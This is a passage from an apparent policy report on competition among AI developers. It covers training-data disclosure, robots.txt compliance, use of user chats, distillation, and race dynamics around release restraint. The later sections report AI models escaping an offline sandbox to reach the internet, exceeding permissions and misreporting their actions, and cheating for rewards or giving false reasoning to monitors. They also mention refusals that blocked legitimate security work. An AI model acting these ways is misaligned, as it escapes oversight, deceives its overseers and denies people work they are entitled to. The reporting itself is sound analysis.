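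xAI sued to block the law. It argues that California is unconstitutionally forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that publishing its trade secrets would amount to taking its property without payment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had offered only generalizations about the industry. It had not shown what was distinctive about its own data.

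xAI appealed, and Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the appeal judges seemed skeptical of its case at a hearing on November 18. One of them also asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, so developers still have to comply. Its ruling will decide only whether to suspend the law for now, not whether it is constitutional.

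### Developers who publish everything

Some developers publish the training data itself or the means to rebuild it. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo language models, and offers a tool that finds training passages matching a model's output word for word. Researchers can use it to check whether a model copied an answer. Open developers also get the best grades on AIAL's tracker. The French company Pleias has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss universities behind the Apertus models have an A and an A+.

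A developer that publishes its data in full loses some of its advantage over rivals. IBM told Wan and colleagues that one of its small models cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing. If a company in IBM's position published the finished dataset, competitors could get the results of that work for free.

Disclosing training data also creates legal risk. In 2020 EleutherAI published the Pile, a large collection of text that included Books3, a set of pirated books. An anti-piracy group had Books3 taken down in 2023, and authors have cited Books3 in lawsuits against companies that trained on it. Companies that kept similar collections private were harder to sue.

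A developer can avoid most of this risk by using only text it has permission to republish, but then it has less to train on. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The 7-billion-parameter models they trained on it did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size, then two years old. They also had a small computing budget, so the limits on data explain only part of the gap with newer models.

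### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, set off a dispute when they described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing working code. The model predicts the shapes of proteins together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The paper outlined the method, and scientists could use the model through a website, at first for only ten predictions a day. They could not use it for commercial work or to test most potential drugs.

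*Nature* normally expects authors to provide their code. It defended publishing DeepMind's paper without it by saying that its editors also consider matters such as biosecurity. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that neither reviewers nor readers could properly test the results. Within days of publication, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and did so that November. Academics still have to apply for the weights, and the terms forbid commercial use.

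By then, rivals had built similar models. Baidu and the startup Chai Discovery released theirs first, and in November a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, which companies can also use freely. These teams could catch up within months because most of the training data were publicly available in the Protein Data Bank. Nobody could rebuild Mythos Preview this way, because Anthropic has withheld the data as well as the code.

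The protest probably sped up the release, but DeepMind also had less to gain from secrecy once others were developing substitutes. *Nature* could have required the code before it accepted the paper, when it had the most leverage.

In January 2026 DeepMind released the code and weights of AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, for noncommercial research. The next month Isomorphic Labs published test results for IsoDDE, its more advanced system for designing drugs, but withheld the code, the weights and most of the method. Isomorphic, like other drug companies, doesn't depend on publishing papers.

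### Science and commercial AI compared

| Question | Genomics and structural biology | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|
| What do they share? | The data | Usually a description of broad kinds of data |
| When? | Preferably within a day under the Bermuda Principles; on publication for protein structures | When a model goes on the European market; before public release in California |
| On what terms? | Free use of public data; approved uses only for patients' data | Anyone can read the description, but few outsiders can see the data |
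| Who checks? | Funders, journal editors and anyone who looks in the archive | The EU's AI Office, California's attorney general and outside graders |
| What does a breach cost? | A grant, a publication or access to data | A fine of up to 3% of turnover in the EU; a possible lawsuit in California; bad publicity |

Commercial developers face the largest possible penalties, but their breaches are much harder to detect. A funder could see when a genome laboratory had released nothing, but if an AI company leaves a dataset out of its summary, outsiders may learn of it only from a leak or a lawsuit. Both fields have exceptions, as drug companies keep many protein structures private and the open AI developers share everything.

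### The reasons companies give

Companies have a good case for keeping some trade secrets. IBM's costs show that preparing data is expensive, and a rival could save money by learning which sources to use and in what proportions. But companies also use this argument to withhold much less sensitive facts. Anthropic told the index's researchers that the size of Claude 4's training data and the identities of the public datasets it used were proprietary. A year later, it gave a minimum size for Opus 5's data and named Common Crawl. xAI argues in court that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals, yet Maynard reports in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI has published a European summary. That summary gives only broad size ranges, so publishing it may have done xAI little harm, but the same is true of the disclosure California requires.

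The risk of copyright lawsuits is probably the best explanation for companies' silence. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and Wan and colleagues say that lawsuits like this discourage companies from being open about their data. In August AIAL found that no summary named any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. The legal risk doesn't justify withholding this information, because writers whose work a company copied need it to enforce their rights.

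Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations or medical records, but it doesn't justify refusing to say whether a company trained on them. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Opus 5 on some user conversations without publishing them.

The safety evidence supports withholding only narrow kinds of data, such as the hazardous biology text that O'Brien and colleagues kept private. A list of the news sites a company crawled would do little to help someone make a weapon. Biosecurity concerns could justify checking who receives AlphaFold 3's weights, but they don't explain why the terms forbid commercial use.

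## Keeping to limits on data collection when rivals collect more

Anthropic says its crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, follows site owners' instructions. This claim is unusually easy to test because the owners' servers record each visit. A developer that keeps its crawler off a site when asked gets less text than a rival that ignores the request. Developers face the same temptation to ignore limits on collecting their users' conversations and the outputs of rivals' models.

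### How robots.txt works

Site owners leave instructions for crawlers in a text file called robots.txt, which the software engineer Martijn Koster designed in 1994. Koster, Illyes and colleagues set out the current standard in *RFC 9309*. The file sits at a fixed address on the site and contains groups of rules, each listing the crawlers it covers and the parts of the site they may or may not visit. A crawler follows the group that names it, or the group marked with an asterisk if none does. If neither exists, it may go anywhere. For example, an owner can block GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, from the whole site and still allow search engines.

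A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. Koster and colleagues write that the rules are "not a form of access authorization" and advise site owners who need to control access to use a security measure such as a login. To exclude a particular crawler, owners also have to know its name, which its operator chooses.

The file's legal force depends on the country. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) concludes that ignoring it is not clearly illegal, in an analysis of contract law. In the European Union, anyone may mine lawfully accessible content for data unless the rights holder has objected in a machine-readable form. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such objections, as Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?*

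### Which crawlers obey

The large developers' training crawlers have a fairly good record of obeying robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports that seven crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, obeyed the file on the researchers' own websites. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file but did not obey it. Of 23 crawlers that served smaller companies' AI assistants, 20 never fetched it.

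Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They changed the robots.txt rules on a busy university website every two weeks and recorded how crawlers responded. Average compliance was 62% when they asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, 31% when they limited most crawlers to one folder, and 26% when they banned most of them entirely. Under the full ban, a crawler's compliance was the share of its requests that went to robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to visit.

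| Crawler | Company | Had the company promised to obey? | Score under the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 1.00 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 0.20 |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 0.04 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0.03 |

Apple's score is hard to interpret because its crawler obeyed in the earlier test. Other programs can use a well-known crawler's name, and some crawlers check the file so rarely that they miss a change. Kim and colleagues found evidence of both problems but did not establish which one explained Apple's result.

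Compliance with robots.txt is much weaker when an assistant fetches a page to answer a user's question. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the promise to obey robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches these pages for ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI and Perplexity argue that the file may not apply because a person requested the page. Google took a similar position in March 2026. Anthropic says all three of its crawlers obey the file, including the one that fetches pages for users.

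ChatGPT-User scored 1.00 under the full ban in early 2025. By the last quarter of that year, 42% of its visits were to sites that had disallowed it, according to TollBit figures in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. For all AI crawlers, TollBit put the share of visits that bypassed the file at 30%, up from 13% in its second-quarter report. TollBit sells licensing and monitoring services, so it benefits when publishers worry about crawlers. It also counts a visit as bypassing the file even if the crawler's operator never promised to obey it.

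OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a single page, since a person's web browser doesn't check robots.txt either. It is less convincing when an assistant reads many pages and the person visits none of them. The practice also puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT can open pages that Claude's crawler has to skip.

A company that limits its own crawling can reduce its disadvantage by getting the same content from a search engine. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. They built 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different invented details, such as a person's hometown, then asked chatbots about the sites. The details in a chatbot's answer revealed which crawler had supplied them. Ten of 18 chatbots returned details shown only to search engines' crawlers. Claude's came from the search engine Brave, an arrangement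 that was already public. Six chatbots returned details shown to visitors posing as ordinary browsers.

Seiden and colleagues then used robots.txt to ban all crawlers. Twelve of the chatbots still returned content from the sites, both during the ban and in a separate test with the sites offline. Search engines or the chatbots' owners had already stored the pages, so this does not prove that the chatbots' crawlers broke the rules. But a site owner who objects after publication may be too late, and keeping content out of chatbots may require removing it from search engines as well.

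### How quickly websites closed

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) of the Data Provenance Initiative measured the first wave of restrictions. They traced the history of 14,000 websites whose text appears in three public training collections. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that fully barred at least one major AI organization or web archive. By April 2024 this share had risen to 5% to 7%, and for the largest sources it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. Sites that restricted crawling in their terms of service accounted for 45% of the text in one collection, C4.

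Websites' restrictions on data collection affected competing AI companies unevenly. Sites that supplied 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sources barred OpenAI, while sites that supplied 4.1% barred Meta. Owners had excluded the companies they had heard of, which gave the others an advantage.

Newer figures depend heavily on which sites researchers count. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites. In November 2026, 16.8% of those with a readable robots.txt file barred GPTBot, but only 6.7% barred the crawler for ChatGPT's search. Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found much lower rates of objection to AI training, from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. The studies don't measure how much text is restricted, so they can't show whether the trend that Longpre and colleagues found has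 continued.

Many owners did not choose these settings. Lawenda attributes 78% of the Czech objections to the default of one online-shop platform, Shoptet. Defaults of this kind reached 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1%. The rate of objection is therefore poor evidence of whether owners consent or object. It is also legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision.

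### Blocking, payment and lawsuits

Crawlers follow robots.txt only voluntarily, so site owners have turned to services that block them. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network handles more than 20% of web domains, began offering a one-click block and a way to charge crawlers per visit. A year later, it let customers set separate rules for search, training and assistants acting for users. For sites that joined on or after September 15, 2026, it blocks training crawlers and assistants by default on pages with advertisements.

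Cloudflare also decided that a crawler used for both search and training, such as Google's, must meet the stricter of the two rules. As Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules*, a small site that wants to appear in search results may otherwise have to let the search company train on its pages, which favors established search companies and tempts newcomers to hide their crawlers. Cloudflare profits from selling these controls, but its argument about competition is sound. A company that uses separate crawlers lets site owners refuse training, so it loses text that a company with a combined crawler can keep.

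Publishers face a competitive problem too. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. If only one publisher blocks crawlers, it may lose readers while depriving the AI company of little, because the company can use other publishers' reporting.

Payment has not solved this so far. Digiday reports that scraping kept growing despite licensing deals, and that readers became less likely to click through from AI tools, even to publishers with deals. Cloudflare has since moved from charging crawlers for each visit toward paying publishers when an answer uses their work. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a common protocol for consent and compensation, because publishers can only state a preference in robots.txt. A payment system also needs a way to refuse crawlers that don't pay.

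Lawsuits have given website owners mixed results. Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity in 2025, accusing it of taking Reddit content from Google's search results. A retailer won an early court order against a shopping assistant that did not identify itself as an AI agent, but a US appeals court overturned the order in August 2026, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026).

### What researchers and archives lose

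Academics and AI companies both use the Common Crawl archive. Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* found that 75% of 100 leading news sites blocked the archive's crawler, compared with 62% for GPTBot. No other training crawler was blocked as often. Publishers have a good reason to block it, because AI companies can train on the archive without sending their own crawlers. But blocking it also keeps those pages from historians and social scientists who use the archive.

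The barriers also distort research in ways that are easy to miss. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that automated visits to 10,000 websites met hidden blocks on 7% to 15% of them, depending on browser settings. Of the published web studies it surveyed, 83% did not report such losses. Lawenda found that a list of Slovak sites drawn from Common Crawl missed about a third of the objections to AI training, because it rarely included sites that had barred Common Crawl's crawler.

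Developers who obey the rules may also end up with worse text. Lawenda cites *Is Misinformation More Open?*, which found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A company can filter out the misinformation, but it can't replace the missing reporting without a license, which large companies can afford more easily than universities can.

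### Users' conversations

A website can refuse a crawler, but people can't use a chatbot without sending the company what they type. Their main protection is the company's default setting, and Lawenda's figures on site owners suggest that few people change defaults.

Anthropic used to have a stricter default than its main rivals. It generally did not train on consumers' conversations unless they had agreed, for example by sending feedback. In August 2025, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* asked users of its free and paid personal plans to choose whether to allow training. The switch on the notice was on by default. If users left it on, Anthropic could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions, and keep them for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not apply to business customers.

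OpenAI and Google already trained on consumers' chats by default and let them opt out. King and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. They concluded that all six appeared to use chats for training by default, and that some kept them indefinitely. A policy shows what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it does. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't easily check.

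Anthropic said the data would help it improve its models and safeguards. The change also brought its terms closer to its rivals', as one would expect if competition had caused it, but the timing alone does not prove that it did. The exception for business customers is better evidence of commercial pressure. Companies that buy AI services can negotiate contracts and take a large account elsewhere, so a developer that trained on their documents would risk losing their business. Individual consumers have much less bargaining power.

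### When more users make a better product

Developers want these conversations partly because a product with more users collects more data, which can improve the product and attract still more users. If this feedback loop is strong, a company that declines to train on chats could fall further behind each year.

The loop weakens when a company learns little from additional data. Suppose two companies ask users which of two answers they prefer. The typical error in the measured percentage is at most 50/√n points, where n is the number of ratings. With 1,000 ratings the error is about 1.6 points, and a rival with 100 times as many ratings has an error of about 0.16 points. If both companies collect a thousand times as many ratings, their errors fall to about 0.05 and 0.005 points. The rival still has 100 times as much data, but no user would notice the difference. The rival's advantage lasts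 longer for rare questions, on which the smaller company may have almost no data.

Hagiu and Wright's (2023) *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* analyzes this kind of competition and distinguishes learning across users, in which one customer's data improve the product for everybody, from learning about a particular user. The second kind makes it harder for that customer to leave, because a new provider would start with no data about them. A chatbot that remembers a person's projects may therefore keep them as a customer even if a rival's model is equally good.

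Studies of older products have had mixed results. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found little evidence that search results got worse when search engines kept users' data for less time. This suggests that old searches lose their value, but it does not show that having many current users is worthless. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found in *Complementarities in learning from data* that Yahoo's results improved as it collected more searches for the same phrase, and improved faster when it knew more about the people searching. Bajari and colleagues (2019) found that Amazon's sales forecasts improved with a longer history of each product but not with a larger number of products.

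DeepSeek built R1 before its chatbot had a mass audience, so a company could reach R1's level without a large stock of user conversations. But coding sessions may be more valuable than ordinary chats, because they often show whether the model's work succeeded. No study has measured how much a leading developer would lose by not using its users' data, so a company cannot yet prove that it needs this data or be sure that it could do without it.

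### Distillation

A rival can also get some of the benefit of a company's data by training on its model's answers, a practice called distillation. Major US developers forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, although they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. Publishers who object to AI training and AI companies that object to distillation make a similar complaint that others are using their work to compete with them.

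In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it is still unclear how much the copying helped. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges, but a small number of well-chosen answers can help teach a model to reason.

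DeepSeek had responded to an earlier form of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI. This is plausible, because such text is now common online, but it does not address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek is at least consistent in that R1's license lets other developers train on its outputs.

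The US companies have a stronger case about the false accounts than about the copying, because a person who opens an account under a false name breaks an agreement, whereas a crawler's operator may never have agreed to anything. But a contract is hard to enforce against a company in another country, and it does not cover someone who finds the outputs on the open web.

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Sharing helps because a copier that one company bans can move to another. Rivals rarely defend a limit on data collection together. These three have an obvious reason to do so, since they all lose when someone copies their models, but they have not given website owners the same help.

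Developers have also added technical barriers. They look for accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions, and some ask customers to prove their identity. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage.

These measures affect honest researchers as well as copiers. Someone testing a model for bias or dangerous behavior may need to send thousands of similar questions, which can look like distillation, and a summary can leave out the reasoning they want to study. A provider could reduce the harm by registering such researchers in advance and exempting their accounts from automatic bans. Those researchers would then need permission from the company they were investigating, so it would be better for an independent body to decide who qualifies.

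## Keeping to release restraint when rivals release

A developer that holds back a finished model can lose customers within weeks, whereas one that limits its own data collection may fall behind slowly. If a rival releases a similar model, holding back also does little to protect the public. Restraint can therefore fail even when every developer would prefer that all of them held back.

### A two-company example

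Suppose two companies have each built a model that would be risky to release. The table shows what each choice is worth to a company, in arbitrary units. The figures for releasing already include an expected loss of 10 to the company from lawsuits, fines or lost trust if its model causes harm.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 100 | 80 |
| Company releases | 110 | 90 |

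A company that releases gets 110 instead of 100 if its rival holds back, and 90 instead of 80 if its rival releases. Releasing is better either way, so both companies release and get 90 each, although each would have got 100 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the leading AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

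Suppose the releaser's expected cost of harm rises from 10 to 25. Releasing is then worth 95 if the rival holds back and 75 if the rival releases, so holding back becomes the better choice in both cases. Any cost above 20 would have this effect. The cost could rise because penalties grow or because a company becomes more likely to pay them. A company with a 10% chance of paying 100 expects to lose 10. If the chance rises to 25%, it expects to lose 25.

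Trust between the companies does not help in the original table, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by releasing. Trust would help if the extra penalty fell only on a company that released alone, perhaps because the public blames whoever goes first. Releasing alone would then be worth 95 and releasing together would still be worth 90, so each company would want to match the other. A company would do better by holding back if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

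Companies also make these decisions repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other releases, then releases every time after that. With the original figures, a company that breaks the arrangement gains 10 once and loses 10 in every later round, which is worthwhile only if it values each round less than half as much as the one before. This should favor restraint among companies that expect to compete for years. The arrangement won't work if a company can hide a breach or believes that one model will decide the contest.

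The table includes only the companies' own gains and losses, so harm to other people matters only to the extent that the companies expect to pay for it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even without competition. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even if all of them mean well.

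If ten developers judge independently and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a release is safe, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty developers it is 64%. To keep the chance at 5% for a group of ten, each developer's chance of error would have to be only about 0.5%.

Real developers tend to make the same mistakes because they read the same research, use similar tests and hire one another's staff. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrong release would be 5%, but all ten would make that release at once.

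Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgment, for example by following a majority vote. A developer could ask whether others with the same evidence would release the model, though this is difficult when companies keep their evidence secret. Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one could block a release that would do good.

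### Race models and cooperation

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* models a race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Each unit of safety reduces the team's progress by one unit. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity (e), which measures how much a team loses if a rival wins safely.

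Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and each values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the probability that its win is safe, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It will do so unless accepting defeat, worth s(1 − e), is at least as good. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without prompting the other team to cut its safety and win.

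| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

A narrow lead and hostility between teams both make disaster more likely, and adding teams can too. Less obviously, knowing where everyone stands can also increase the danger, because teams then know how much safety they must give up to win.

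The model assumes a single race with one winner and a disaster that ruins the racers along with everybody else. AI companies release new systems every few months, share the market and sometimes regain a lost lead, so they have more reason to be careful than the racers in the model. But much of the harm they cause can fall on other people, which reduces their reason to be careful. The model also leaves out agreements between teams, and companies would need the same information about one another to check whether an agreement was being kept.

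Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to do so, gains more when everyone cooperates, loses less when it cooperates alone, gains less by exploiting others' restraint, and loses more when nobody cooperates. The last four correspond to the 100, 80, 110 and 90 in the two-company table. Joint safety research, outside oversight and rewards for meeting safety standards could all change these numbers.

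Their analysis depends on companies agreeing that a careless race would be bad for all of them. A company that thinks the risks are exaggerated, or that expects to win outright, sees different payoffs. Cooperation among a few American companies also does not bind a developer elsewhere that publishes open weights.

### Safety frameworks and rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a safety framework, and all three left themselves room to respond to competitors.

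OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Models with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes, also need safeguards during development. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and conclude that adjusting would not meaningfully increase them. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

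Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version instead promises a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) makes the broadest reservation, that Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

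OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check, since it names an event and requires an announcement. But it could let the least careful company set the standard. If a rival's safeguards rated 3 out of 10, OpenAI could lower its own from 8 to 4 and still be more protective, provided it judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic's condition can fail even if everyone acts in good faith, because two closely matched companies could each believe the other was ahead. Google does not specify how many organizations have to act, or which ones.

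These escape clauses make sense given the two-company example, in which a company that holds back alone gets the worst result. An unconditional promise might also be less believable. However, if every company makes its restraint depend on the others, none has to hold back first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raised this objection to Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, which applied only if every rival did the same, and predicted that at least one rival would always refuse.

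### OpenAI's pauses

Several times in 2026, OpenAI was the first developer to pause training or a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pauses that followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* cover the autumn pauses. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

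| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | Research runs in which leading models could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | Different for each run; many were still paused in mid-August |
| Summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To strengthen monitoring and containment | Two weeks |
| Summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended | No end date given in August |
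| September 20 | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
| September 28 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions | Release canceled |

In the September 20 incident, a model that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. In August it had said that staff should pause a run within 30 minutes of its most serious kind of alert unless they could show it was a false alarm. If this alert was that serious, the company missed its own standard.

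OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, and some agents reached the live internet. The company fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training on October 1.

OpenAI said that the summer's security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Some of the delay is now routine, because the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

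OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a developer holding back a model while a rival released one. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the cancellation came on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 and just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI still planned to train the same underlying model further. But a model that ignores its permissions and misleads users about what it has done is also a bad product, so OpenAI probably gave up less than if it had withheld a model customers would have liked.

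Outside pressure had also given OpenAI more to lose by releasing. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Several senior safety staff had left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would leave if OpenAI did not pause. Pressures like these can have the same effect as the rise from 10 to 25 in the two-company example.

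### Anthropic's delays

In August, days before OpenAI announced its first pauses, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. By November it was delaying too, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Anthropic said it needed at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse.

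Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches replied that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. But the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would be legally risky, so the delay is probably real, even though outsiders can't verify its dates.

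An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June.

### Pressure to release

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that Anthropic had updated its Fable and Mythos models after customers complained about cost, data storage and refusals. Safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session.

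These figures don't show that Anthropic became less careful. Blocking legitimate work causes problems, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help it investigate an attack. An assessor would also need to know how many harmful requests the new safeguards let through.

At about the same time, OpenAI announced that it would soon release GPT-6 Astra widely, although it had rated the model's cybersecurity skills as critical. It reserved the strongest of those skills for trusted testers and warned that its safeguards might interrupt honest users. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. Anthropic and OpenAI both released under similar pressure from investors, though Anthropic loosened its safeguards while OpenAI accepted some inconvenience to customers.

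Other launches continued through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called on the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the company's shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the call to slow down did not describe the company's own development or release timelines.

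### Models that stay inside the company

In November, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most advanced unreleased models could be released safely. Infobae summarizes two technical worries, that more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and that they show less of their reasoning or give false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff thought these problems could be solved. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, or to keep future ones for internal use.

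Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how widespread these concerns are. The concerns are more believable because both companies had publicly described models that broke out of test environments or gained unauthorized access.

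Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold a model back even to its own disadvantage, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

Anthropic is right about internal models. The system that reached the internet on September 20 was a research model still in training, so no rule about public release would have prevented the incident. Keeping a model internal also means fewer outsiders can study it.

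A company can also gain a competitive advantage from a model it uses only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff used an unreleased model heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trained exploratory models that it did not intend to release. A company that withholds a model from customers but uses it to build the next one gives up sales but keeps competing, so its rivals have good reason to doubt that it has slowed down.

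Anthropic's partial answer is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research may continue during that time. The wait limits internal use directly, but Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research.

### The case for slowing down together

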